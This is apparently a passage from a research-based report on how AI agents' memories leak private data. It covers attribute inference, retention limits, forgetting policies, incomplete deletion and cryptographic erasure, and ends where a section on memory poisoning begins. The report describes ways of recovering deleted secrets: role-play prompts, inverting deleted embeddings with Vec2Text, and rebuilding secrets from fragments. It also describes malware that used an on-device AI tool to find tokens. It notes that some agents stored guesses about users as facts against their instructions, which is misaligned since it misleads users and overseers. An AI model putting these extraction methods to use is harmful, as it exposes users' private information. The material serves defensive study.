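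Checking the agent's messages for sensitive words can also miss private information that the recipient could infer. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants handle 950 routine tasks, such as booking a hotel, for users with a private condition on record. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the condition in fewer than 1% of tests. But another model, playing the recipient, could still work it out in 16% to 25% of tests, after subtracting guesses that were right by chance. It had three guesses for each of five messages. Most hotel staff would infer diabetes from a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, even if the message didn't contain the word.

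### When remembering makes people say more

What the agent remembers also affects what new information it receives and can store. Suppose Marta reports another login problem and the agent asks whether it is holding up the month-end payroll again. She might reply that it is, and that she is doing a colleague's share this month as well. The agent would then have confirmed something it had only inferred and learned a new fact about her colleague.

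Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this with 300 simulated users based on anonymized American census records. Each user had 24 attributes, such as income, occupation and disability, and talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. In half the runs, the agent could consult summaries of earlier sessions during the conversation. In the other half, the same kind of summaries were stored but hidden from the agent. At intervals, a model read all the summaries and tried to guess the user's attributes.

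With all four models tested, more of the users' attributes were eventually guessed correctly from the record when the agent had been using its memory, and the gap generally grew over time. Early on, memory could reduce what the record revealed, because conversations were shorter when users didn't have to repeat themselves. Later, the agent's own remarks caused the record to reveal more. In 38.1% of its replies, the agent mentioned something about the user that it knew only from an earlier session. After the opening message, users whose agent had memory stated one of their attributes in 18.5% of messages, compared with 12.1% for users whose agent had none. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember yet, the two groups were almost the same.

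To check that the remarks were the cause, the researchers continued some runs for ten more sessions and edited the agent's replies. Removing every mention of an attribute reduced later disclosures of it 2.3 times as much as the effect on the user's next message alone would predict. Each remark seems to lead to a confirmation from the user, which goes into memory and prompts another remark.

Users could do little about these guesses. To correct a wrong one, they had to reveal the right answer. If they ignored it, the summary often recorded it as fact, despite instructions to record only what the user had said. In runs where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss it more often than those with it, by 14 percentage points, so a refusal was also a clue to whether the user was insured.

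The most effective remedy was to instruct the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm any of these attributes unless the user had raised them, without changing what was stored. In tests with two of the models, this reduced what the record revealed to about the level without memory. Replies were just as helpful as before, and most of the improvement in continuity between sessions remained. Anonymizing the summaries before storing them removed most of that improvement, and anonymizing the user's messages removed nearly all of it.

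This seems to favor changing how the agent talks over limiting what it stores, but the experiment measured only how much the agent learned about its users and did not test the instruction against an attacker. The summaries also still contained a good deal about each user that a thief could read. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, although all eight people in a pilot also revealed more with memory switched on.

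A help desk agent has less need than a personal assistant to sound as if it knows people. It can greet Marta by asking what the problem is, and it can mark its guesses about her as guesses, so that it doesn't later treat them as facts just because she didn't correct them.

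## How long should memories last?

An agent that stores a few facts a day will have thousands after a few years unless something removes the old ones. The simplest solution is a time limit, but ChatGPT doesn't apply one to most of what it stores.

### What ChatGPT and other products keep by default

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat, archived or not, stays in the user's account until the user deletes it or, in an organization's workspace, a retention policy removes it. Memories that ChatGPT has saved separately remain after the chat they came from is deleted, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives no expiry date for them.

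| Item | How long it lasts by default | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Regular or archived chat | Until someone deletes it | A workspace retention policy |
| Deleted chat | Leaves the account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Security or legal obligations |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Saving it makes it a regular chat |
| Saved memory | No expiry date | The user can delete it, though logs of it may last another 30 days |
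| Details drawn from past chats | Varies as ChatGPT updates them | Turning the feature off schedules them for deletion within 30 days |
| File saved to the user's library | Until someone deletes the file | A workspace retention policy |

Some of the controls do less than a user might expect. Turning memory off doesn't delete any past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to mention a subject but doesn't delete the source. Either setting might spare Marta an awkward reminder, but somebody who got into her account could still open the old chats.

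Administrators can set retention policies for their workspaces, within limits. The listing for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agents app on Slack gives a minimum retention period of 90 days, so a company couldn't set a 30-day limit there. Legal duties can also lengthen these periods, an exception OpenAI repeated when it answered users' questions about a court order connected with The New York Times's demands for data.

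OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and describes them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). An agent like this presumably gathers more information than an assistant that waits for questions, and anything it writes into a connected app is also subject to that app's retention rules.

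Other products also tend to keep stored data, such as Claude's searchable chat history and Azure SRE Agent's session insights. OpenClaw's dreaming process favors entries that the agent recalls often, so using a memory can make it last longer.

### How much would an intruder find?

Deleting memories after a fixed time limits how many an intruder can read. Suppose an agent writes *r* sensitive entries a day, the software deletes each one after *T* days, and an intruder can read the store for *D* days. If the agent has been running for longer than *T* days, the intruder finds *rT* entries on arrival. The agent writes another *rD* during the intrusion, so the intruder can read *r*(*T* + *D*) entries in total.

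There are figures for *D* from real break-ins. Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, publishes the median dwell time, the time intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. The average was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to network equipment.

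The table assumes that the agent writes two sensitive entries a day. That number is only an illustration, as are the time limits.

| Time limit | Thief copies the store once | Intruder stays 14 days | 122 days | 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after three years of use | 2,190 | 2,218 | 2,434 | 2,976 |
| 365 days | 730 | 758 | 974 | 1,516 |
| 30 days | 60 | 88 | 304 | 846 |
| 1 day | 2 | 30 | 246 | 788 |

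Cutting the limit from a year to 30 days keeps 670 entries from intruders, however long they stay. That is 88% of what an intruder would otherwise see in a typical stay of 14 days, but only 44% in a stay of 393 days. Cutting the limit from 30 days to one protects just 58 more entries. If a thief copies the files once, as the infostealer that took one user's OpenClaw memories did, those 58 are still most of the remaining exposure. But the shorter limit is hardly worth the inconvenience against a BRICKSTORM intruder, who stays much longer.

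A time limit can't reduce the *rD* entries that the agent writes while the intruder is watching. To reduce those, the company has to store less or detect the intruder sooner. Storing less is the only one of the three measures that reduces both parts of the total, so halving *r* halves every number in the table.

Waiting for signs of a break-in before shortening the limit would be risky. In 2025, the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group getting access was 22 seconds (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A thief also doesn't have to read hundreds of entries by hand. In one case that Mandiant investigated, the QUIETVAULT malware used an AI tool already on the victim's machine to help find access tokens.

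The 14-day figure is a rough guide to how long an intruder might be reading an agent's memory. It covers only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so it omits undiscovered ones. An intruder may also need several days to reach the agent's memory store, or may start on the machine that holds it. A company that expects intruders like Volt Typhoon, which kept some footholds for at least five years, should use a much larger *D*.

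### Old entries are usually worth less

The model so far treats a note from last year as being as useful to an intruder as one from this morning. To allow for ageing, suppose an entry is worth 1 when the agent writes it and exp(−*t*/90) after *t* days. It then loses half its value in about two months and more than 98% in a year. Adding up the value of everything in the store when the intruder arrives gives:

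*r* × 90 × (1 − exp(−*T*/90))

With two entries a day, the total value of the stored entries is 177 under a 365-day limit and 51 under a 30-day limit. The shorter limit removes 92% of the entries kept under the longer one but only 71% of their value, because the oldest entries are worth the least. Without any limit, the total value would level off at 180, so if this rate of ageing is right, a one-year limit does almost nothing for security even though it deletes a lot of data.

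The figure of 90 is an assumption, and the right number varies widely with the kind of information. The next table uses three invented rates, again with two entries a day.

| How fast the information ages | Example | 365-day limit | 30-day limit | 1-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−*t*/7) | Tokens that soon expire | 14.0 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| exp(−*t*/90) | Known faults, current projects | 177 | 51 | 2.0 |
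| exp(−*t*/1,000) | Who runs payroll | 612 | 59 | 2.0 |

For tokens, a 30-day limit removes only about 1% of the value, because nearly all of it is in the newest entries. A 90-day rule would have done little for Okta's customers for the same reason. For facts that hardly age, the 30-day limit removes 90% of the value, which is almost as large as the share of entries it removes.

However, most entries also become less useful to the agent as they age, so a time limit has to take into account their value to both the agent and a thief. A short limit makes most sense where a thief can use the information for longer than the agent can. The agent needed the directory password for a few minutes at most, while a thief could use it until somebody changed it. The entry about Marta's sick leave was never useful for repairs and could embarrass her for years. A fixed number of days doesn't suit the login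 server's address, which stops being useful to both the agent and a thief when somebody moves the server.

### Letting software choose what to forget

Developers can have the software select which entries to delete instead of setting a fixed limit. The table compares the main approaches and gives the error each is most likely to cause at Marta's help desk.

| Approach | What it deletes | Longest an entry can last | Likely mistake |
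|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Everything older than *T* days | *T* days | Deletes the repair for a fault that happens once a year |
| Least recently used | Entries the agent has gone longest without retrieving | No maximum | Keeps a password because the agent often retrieves it |
| Decay by importance | Entries with the lowest scores | No maximum | Scores a remark about Marta above a repair |
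| Limits by sensitivity | Everything past the limit for its category | The limit for its category | Puts a password in the wrong category |

Least-recently-used deletion and scoring usually start only when the store is full, so neither guarantees that any entry will ever be deleted. If a store can hold 1,000 entries and deletes the oldest first, it keeps each entry for 500 days when it gains two a day, but for only ten days when it gains 100 a day. How long personal data lasts then depends on the size of the store and the amount of traffic, which would be hard to justify to a regulator.

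Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, describes a memory design called MaRS that can use several of these methods. MaRS estimates how useful each entry is from things like how recently the agent used it and how closely it relates to current goals. It then subtracts a penalty for sensitivity and divides by the entry's length:

score = (usefulness − λ × sensitivity) ÷ length

When the store exceeds its budget, MaRS deletes the lowest-scoring entries first. The weight λ sets how much sensitivity lowers a score, which can change which entry is deleted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the directory password has a usefulness of 0.6, a sensitivity of 1 and a length of 10 tokens (words or parts of words), and the repair note has values of 0.9, 0.2 and 100. With λ at 0.5, the password scores 0.010 and the note 0.008, so MaRS would delete the note and keep the password. The password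 scores higher here because it is short and the formula divides by length. With λ at 1, the password's score is negative, and MaRS would delete it first.

Alqithami also argues that deleting the least recently used entries is the best policy if usefulness decays exponentially after each use. The proof holds only if all entries start out equally valuable, which isn't true of a help desk's notes.

MaRS includes a benchmark, FiFA, that compares forgetting policies in a simulated social world. Each of its 300 runs had 15 agents that met people, worked on projects and dealt with crises. Memory budgets ranged from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The overall score combines conversational coherence, goals completed, accuracy about people, privacy and cost. The hybrid policy removes stale entries, summarizes related ones, and then applies the scores.

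| Policy | Overall score | Goals completed | Privacy score | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at random | 0.635 | 7.8% | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| Oldest first | 0.602 | 6.1% | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Lowest score first | 0.601 | 7.1% | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | 0.590 | 5.8% | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 6.9% | 0.768 | 0.730 |

The paper's abstract reports that the hybrid policy scored best, at about 0.911, but the detailed results rank it last of the five. Random deletion came first partly because of how FiFA scores are calculated. It takes little compute, which helps its score. The accuracy measure also counts only the statements an agent makes about people, so an agent that rarely mentions anyone can get a perfect accuracy score.

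The differences in privacy were too small to be statistically significant. FiFA's privacy score mostly covers what agents disclose and whether they keep data past its deadline, so it wouldn't show what a thief could read in the store. The size of the memory budget also made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that a small memory does no harm, because the agents failed at more than nine in ten goals under every policy and could not have done much worse.

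In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested scoring on real records from a China Mobile customer service assistant. They compared a memory that could keep only 70% of the records with one that could keep them all. The score rewarded quality, business value and recent use, and penalized sensitive or dangerous content. The "dangerous" records were 1,000 examples of content such as hate speech and violence that the researchers added from a public dataset.

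The limited memory deleted all the dangerous records, and searches ran about 1.3 times as fast. It did much worse with sensitive records, such as those containing addresses, phone numbers or financial details, and kept 54% of them in the data from Guangdong province. The weights probably explain this. A sensitive record lost 0.2 points but gained 0.4 for each extra point of quality, so a detailed answer about a named customer could easily outrank a vague one that named no customer.

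The system also deleted about 30% of the records labeled important, while keeping 99.99% of those labeled general, which were low-quality or only about navigating menus. The score was supposed to do the opposite, yet Gu and colleagues describe the system as "aggressively pruning low-value" information. They measured storage, speed and which records survived, but not whether the assistant still answered customers well, so the effect of losing the important records is unknown.

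In a second set of records from all 31 provinces, nearly half were sensitive. A memory system that deletes 30% of such a store can't remove all the sensitive records, even if it deletes nothing else. A company that wants to remove them all needs a rule for sensitive records, not just a cap on the store's size.

### When forgetting improves the work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on performance in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They tested three agents that saved past tasks and used them as examples for new ones. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks in network traffic.

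All three agents tended to copy their examples. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the agent's output usually resembled the old output, including any mistakes. If the agent then saved a result with a mistake in it, it had another bad example to copy later. The hospital agent got 16.9% of questions right with a fixed set of 100 correct examples, but only 13.0% when it also saved everything it did. When it saved only correct results, it got 38.9%.

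The researchers then tried two ways of deleting records. The first removed records the agent had rarely retrieved over a given period. The second removed records the agent had used several times with poor results. A judge rated these results and also decided what the agent could save. In some tests the judge had the correct answers, and in others it was a language model without them.

| Agent | Judge | No deletion | Delete rarely used records | Delete records with poor results |
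|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Has the answers | 38.9% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Hospital records | Language model | 31.4% | 30.3% | 32.0% |
| Driving | Has the answers | 50.9% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Driving | Language model | 37.0% | 36.4% | 34.0% |
| Network attacks | Has the answers | 63.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| Network attacks | Language model | 60.7% | 59.6% | 53.1% |

Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge knew the answers. With the language model as judge, it hurt two of them, presumably because the model rated some good records as bad. This kind of deletion suits a help desk fairly well, because a help desk can often check whether a repair worked. If Marta can log in afterwards and doesn't reopen the ticket, the note about the repair is probably sound. An agent that gives strategy advice would find it much harder to tell which of its memories had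 helped.

This kind of deletion reduced exposure only slightly, since most of the records stayed. Deleting rarely used records shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 percentage points. When the two methods were combined and the judge had the answers, the network agent did about as well with 82 records as it had with 860. This agrees with the earlier finding that a strict cap on memory did not measurably harm performance in simulated household tasks.

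Xiong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, and their agents worked through a long series of similar tasks. A help desk also handles faults that come up once a year, and software that deletes notes nobody has used recently will delete the notes on those faults first. The remaining notes describe the systems the agent works on most, which are likely to be the ones an intruder wants to know about. Deleting 80% of the stored notes may therefore remove much less than 80% of what is useful to an intruder.

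### Separate limits for separate kinds of entry

Setting limits by sensitivity avoids some of these problems, because passwords and personal details don't have to be kept as long as repair notes. None of these experiments tested this separately, but the exposure model gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose that of every four sensitive entries the help desk agent writes, one is a credential, one is a personal detail and two are environment knowledge. The agent still writes two entries a day, and the intruder still stays 14 days. Under the separate limits, the agent refuses to store credentials, deletes personal details after 10 days and keeps environment knowledge for a year.

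| Kind of entry | Seen with one 30-day limit | Seen with separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 22 | 0 |
| Personal details | 22 | 12 |
| Environment knowledge | 44 | 379 |
| Total | 88 | 391 |

The intruder sees more than four times as many entries with the separate limits, but none of them is a password. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the company otherwise protects its environment knowledge. If the notes contain only pointers to an inventory with its own access controls, keeping them for a year may be reasonable. If they list addresses and known weaknesses, a 30-day limit could be worth the occasional lost repair.

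The separate limits also depend on the software recognizing each kind of entry. Suppose the filter misses one credential in ten and files it with the environment knowledge, where it stays for a year. The intruder would then find about 19 credentials, almost as many as with the single 30-day limit. Reducing the limit for environment knowledge to 90 days would lower this to about five. The company could also rerun the filter on the whole store every week, so that an improved version might catch what the old one missed.

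## When an agent deletes a memory, is the information gone?

Suppose Marta tells the help desk agent about her sick leave, regrets it and asks the agent to forget it. The agent deletes her message and confirms the deletion. But it may already have copied the information into a summary or a search index. Several other records, none of which mentions sick leave, may also reveal it when combined. Deleting every copy leaves those records in place, so a company has to deal with both problems.

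Current memory systems are very bad at carrying out requests like Marta's. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six systems 135 forget requests in plain language. Some requests covered a single fact, and others covered a period of time or a whole category, such as everything medical. The researchers checked whether each system had originally stored the information, still revealed it after the request, and kept its unrelated memories. They also tried to draw the information out with simple tricks, such as role play and yes-or-no guesses.

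No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, about two out of 135, and most passed none. The systems either left the information open to the tricks or deleted far more than the user had asked. The test is demanding, because everything has to go right for a request to pass. The result also isn't very surprising, since developers have mostly built these systems to remember, and they use deletion mainly to replace outdated facts.

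### Copies in summaries

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* also tested deletion, using the random tokens planted in users' chat histories. Each token was deleted in one of several ways, and the agent was then attacked again. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B when the store held summaries of key facts.

| What the deletion did | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|
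| Nothing | 21% |
| Removed the token from the original messages | 21% |
| Also rewrote the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Removed the token from both messages and summaries | 0% |
| Replaced the token with "[REDACTED]" in both | 0% |

Deleting the token only from the messages made no difference, because every secret the agent could still reveal was in a summary. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was similar, at 22%, and was no higher because summarizing had already dropped most of the tokens. The attacks could recover nothing after any of the three methods that also dealt with the summaries.

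The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and random tokens are unusually easy to delete because software can search for the exact string. A summary might describe Marta's sick leave as "two weeks off to recover", which a search for "sick leave" would miss. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages should handle this better than the other two methods, because the software only has to track which summaries drew on Marta's message and doesn't have to find the remark in them.

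In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran each test twice to rule out lucky guesses. In one run, an invented user told the agent a secret code, the agent built its memory, and the researchers then deleted the user's message. In the other, the user never mentioned the code. At the end of both runs, the researchers asked the agent for the code directly.

The agent never revealed a deleted code when its memory was flat, holding only separate messages. With a hierarchical memory, which had a summary on top of the messages, Qwen2.5-7B revealed the code in 68% of 200 profiles and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. It never produced the code in the control runs. However, the "summary" was just the original messages joined together, so it always contained everything they said. The percentages therefore show how often the model reported a secret that the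 summary contained, and a real summary would leave some secrets out.

Another of their experiments is more worrying because no complete copy survived. Each code had three parts (a region, a word and a number), and the memory held these in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model could rebuild the code, but the models still gave the other two parts in at least 66% of cases, which an audit that counted only complete codes would have missed.

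A deleted secret can also get back into memory. If the agent finds the code in an old summary, mentions it in an answer and saves the answer, it has made a new copy. In one set of tests with Qwen, 76 agents had revealed the code once. All 76 revealed it again in a new session when they could save it, compared with 64 when they couldn't. The other two models showed no consistent effect. A filter that stops the agent from saving the deleted code again prevents this, but it can't remove the copy in the old summary.

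### Copies in indexes and files

Even if the software deletes the summary too, the data may still be on the disk. Many vector databases connect each embedding to others with similar meanings, and searches follow these connections. Removing an embedding would break some connections, so the database usually just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested three such databases by storing 5,000 Wikipedia articles and deleting 500. In ChromaDB, ordinary searches no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers could still read all 500 of their embeddings from the index file. The type of FAISS index they used had no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but its files grew after the deletion.

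A program called Vec2Text can partly turn an embedding back into text. It starts with a guess and keeps adjusting the wording until the guess's embedding is similar to the original. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the locations. In a test on 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, Vec2Text recovered some information from nine.

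How much Vec2Text recovers depends heavily on the text. It recovered almost nothing from intensive care notes written in doctors' shorthand, but the embeddings may stay in a backup for years, and a better program could decode them later. This attack requires access to the database files, so the threat comes from thieves and dishonest administrators rather than from people chatting with the agent.

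Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found a simpler problem in Mem0. They sent it six messages, two of which contained secrets (three in total), and Mem0 wrote 11 memories. They then searched for the topics they wanted it to forget and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design. This history is useful for undoing mistakes, but an infostealer that copied the whole folder would also get the deleted secrets.

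### When other records give the secret away

Suppose the help desk agent has picked up three notes from payroll tickets:

- **A:** Marta and her deputy, Jon, together earn €9,000 a month.
- **B:** Marta earns €1,000 a month more than Jon.
- **C:** Jon earns 80% of what Marta earns.

None of these notes states Marta's salary, but anyone with two of them can work out that it is €5,000. If she asks the agent to forget her salary and it deletes only note A, anyone can still work it out from B and C. The agent has to delete two of the three notes. If a fourth note stated her salary outright, the agent would have to delete that one too.

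Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, call a minimal combination of records that reveals a secret a sufficient set. The sufficient sets here are AB, AC and BC. To forget the secret, the agent must delete every record that states it and at least one record from every sufficient set. Deleting A breaks AB and AC but leaves BC. In general, if any *k* out of *n* records reveal a secret, the agent must delete *n* − *k* + 1 of them. Even then, the last record can reveal something about the secret. If only A survives, a reader still knows that Marta earns less than €9,000.

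MEMCUT tests this on 456 invented secrets hidden in 15 conversations that average 2,893 messages. Somebody states each secret outright at some point, and about eight other messages support it without stating it. No single supporting message is enough to infer the secret, but about 16 different combinations of them are. Removing at least one message from every combination takes three deletions on average and never more than five.

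Zhang and colleagues measured what was left in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets that the model gets right using the agent's own search, so it measures what the agent is likely to find. Residual recovery is the share it gets right when the researchers give it every surviving record connected to the secret, which shows what the agent's memory still contains. Both measures used the same multiple-choice questions, which the model could decline to answer.

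The table shows results for three of the five memory designs, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the last row, the model chose 10 more messages to delete out of 20 that the agent's search returned.

| Deletion | Separate messages: native / residual | Messages and daily summaries: native / residual | Merged summaries only: native / residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 86% / 98% |
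| The explicit statement | 60% / 98% | 40% / 93% | 66% / 89% |
| Ten more messages | 10% / 44% | 16% / 72% | 23% / 42% |

Across all five designs and four models, 85% to 99% of the secrets could still be recovered from the remaining evidence after the explicit statement was deleted, and 39% to 76% after the ten further deletions. The design that stored only separate messages had no summaries, so leftover copies can't explain its results.

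A company that checked the deletion by asking the agent would think it had worked much better than it had. When the evidence was in separate messages, the agent's success rate at answering questions fell from 95% to 10%, but 44% of the secrets could still be worked out. This is partly because the agent used the same search to find messages to delete and to answer questions, so evidence that was hard to find could survive the deletion and then be missed in the test.

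The 20 suggested messages contained only about half of the evidence, so the model could not delete the rest, even though ten deletions should have been more than enough. In a smaller test on 144 secrets, deleting all 20 messages still left 43% to 72% recoverable in the three designs tested. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from 60 suggestions instead of 20 lowered the share still recoverable by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

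In one case, the user wanted the agent to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. To work this out, a reader had to know that the company had hired the firm, who owned it, who the owner's husband was, and what his job was. Two messages supported each of these four facts, so deleting both messages for any one fact would have been enough. The agent found two of the eight messages among its 20 suggestions and deleted them, but they supported different facts, so every fact still had at least one message. With 50 suggestions, it deleted both messages about the marriage, and a reader could no longer make the connection.

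Most of the evidence in that case didn't resemble the user's request, but all of it mentioned a person or firm connected to the request. Following those names would therefore probably find more of the evidence than searching for similar text. It would also help a thief trying to reconstruct the secret.

Deleting more messages can also remove useful ones. In the three designs that wrote summaries, on average more than six of the ten extra deletions removed messages unrelated to the secret. At a help desk, some of those could be repair notes.

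MEMCUT doesn't show how often real secrets can be worked out like this, because the researchers designed every secret to be recoverable from other messages. Residual recovery also assumes somebody has already picked out the relevant records from thousands of others, which an employee chatting with the help desk agent couldn't easily do, though somebody who had copied the store could take as long as they liked.

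### Destroying the key instead of finding the copies

To delete every copy of a fact, the software has to know where the copies are. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing both the matching content and all later messages derived from it, and proposes recording the provenance of every message to make this possible. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that many systems have already lost this information because they summarized old records without recording which ones they used.

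With cryptographic erasure, the software doesn't have to overwrite the copies. It encrypts the data and destroys the key when someone requests deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues used this on their deleted embeddings, and recovery fell to zero. But if a model has already copied the secret into a summary encrypted with a different key, the summary stays readable.

Ameur and colleagues solve this with a system called LinEra, in which the key to a summary depends on the keys to everything it came from. Take the log line that contained the directory password:

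1. The agent reads the log line. LinEra gives it a random tag and computes its key from the tag and a master key.
2. The agent writes a summary of the session. LinEra records everything that the model could see at that moment as the summary's parents, whether or not the model used it.
3. LinEra computes the summary's key from the keys of all its parents and a value of the summary's own. If the agent later writes a note based on the summary, the note's key depends on the summary's key in the same way.
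4. LinEra encrypts the log line, the summary, the note and their embeddings.
5. When someone asks the agent to forget the log line, LinEra changes the master key so that it can still produce every other starting key but not the log line's. This is called puncturing.
6. Without the log line's key, nobody can compute the key to the summary, and without that, nobody can compute the key to the note. All three become unreadable, including any encrypted copies in backups.

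Puncturing works because the master key is the top of a tree of secret numbers. Each number generates the two below it, and the numbers at the bottom are the keys for individual tags. To puncture a key, LinEra destroys every number on the path from the top down to that key and keeps the numbers that branch off the path. The kept numbers can generate all the other keys but not the destroyed one, because the calculation can't practically be run backwards. Each deletion adds at most 32 numbers that the system must store.

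The researchers tested LinEra on ten long conversations from LoCoMo, in which they had planted 71 secrets. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories. After LinEra had processed the forget requests, the attacker got every file and all the current keys, and recovered nothing. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered some information about 70 of the secrets. With a separate key for each record, the attacker still recovered some information about 67, because the model had copied so many of the secrets into summaries and facts.

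### How much else gets erased

LinEra erases a memory even if the model only saw the forgotten message and wrote nothing about it. If each memory draws on *f* messages and the user forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If a user has the agent forget 1% of all messages, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary based on 180 has a 16% chance. A session summary can easily depend on that many because the model's input also includes earlier summaries, each of which depends on older messages.

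The next table compares writing memories from whole sessions with writing them from four messages at a time. In both cases, the researchers had the agent forget a random 1% of the messages. The answer score measures word overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones, on a scale up to 100. It covers only questions still answerable from the remaining messages.

| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
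|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Summarizing four messages at a time is clearly better here, and it gave better answers even before any deletion. The advantage might not hold for a stronger model, since the small one may have been poor at summarizing long sessions. The short notes were also slightly more likely to contain the exact secret (68 of the 71, compared with 60), so a company that uses them without erasing derived memories could retain more secrets than it would with session-length notes.

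Rewriting the lost memories restored the answer scores in both cases. Rewriting the session summaries meant processing 169 of the 272 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. Real deletion requests may do less damage than these random ones. If Marta asks the agent to forget one conversation, the deleted messages are all in the same place and probably affect fewer summaries.

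The researchers also tested a looser rule that counted only the three most similar items as a summary's parents. It erased far fewer memories in an earlier test, but in the main test with session summaries, the attacker could still learn the topic of 13 secrets. The strict rule is safer because it doesn't require the software to judge which messages influenced the model.

LinEra can't remove information in the model's weights or copies that left the system before the deletion request. Its deletion also works only if the old master key is permanently destroyed. A company can keep backups of the encrypted memories, but if a backup also contains the old key, everything in it is readable again. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave a key recoverable from the disk.

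LinEra also doesn't solve the problem that MEMCUT tests. If Marta deletes the message that states her salary, LinEra erases everything derived from that message, but notes A, B and C stay readable because they came from other tickets. Somebody would still have to work out that two of those notes must also be deleted.

### What a test of forgetting can prove

Lin and colleagues propose a standard called verified forgetting. It doesn't require information to be gone in an absolute sense. It sets a limit, ε, on the probability that a test reveals the information after deletion:

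Pr(a test drawn from *Q* reveals *X*) ≤ ε

*X* is the information to forget, and *Q* describes the tests, such as direct questions, reworded questions or longer conversations. The limit must hold for every item the system claims to have forgotten. The company must choose ε before testing, and say which parts of the system it tested and what access the testers had. It should also run the same tests before the deletion, because if they don't reveal the information then, finding nothing afterwards is very little evidence that the information is gone.

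For example, Marta's company could claim that at most 1% of questions of a certain kind, typed into the help desk chat, would reveal her sick leave. This claim is useful because other people can check it, but it doesn't cover someone who reads the database files.

Even within its stated scope, a test with a limited number of questions can't show that the probability is zero. If the company draws *n* questions independently from *Q* and none reveals the secret, the true probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

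| Questions asked, with no leak | Highest probability still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So the company would need about 300 clean results to support its 1% claim. But even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. The company can account for repeated attempts by treating a whole series of questions as one test.

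Testing a deletion with more questions won't help if they are the wrong kind. An attacker chooses the questions most likely to work and may think of one that the testers didn't. MEMCUT's results for native and residual recovery differ so much because they come from two ways of testing the same memory. Someone who tested only through the agent's search would have had no reason to suspect the higher figure.

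The scoring can also be wrong. In one of Saleh and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's and Phi-3's replies contained the secret code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively, yet both models got an official score of zero, which looked like perfect forgetting. The models had been told to put the answer in one place, but the scoring program checked another.

A mathematical proof can cover more attacks than a test. If the encryption is sound, the proof for LinEra covers any attacker with realistic computing power, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. But it applies only to data that LinEra controls, so if another program keeps an unencrypted log of Marta's messages, her secret is still in that log.

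When Marta asks whether her sick leave has been erased from the agent's memory, the company can tell her which records and summaries it deleted and how it tested the result. It should also tell her about any backups or logs it hasn't checked. It can't promise that nobody will ever work out from the remaining records that she was ill.

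## Does forgetting protect an agent from planted memories?

In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behavior. Retention makes this possible, because an agent that kept nothing would be safe again as soon as the session ended.

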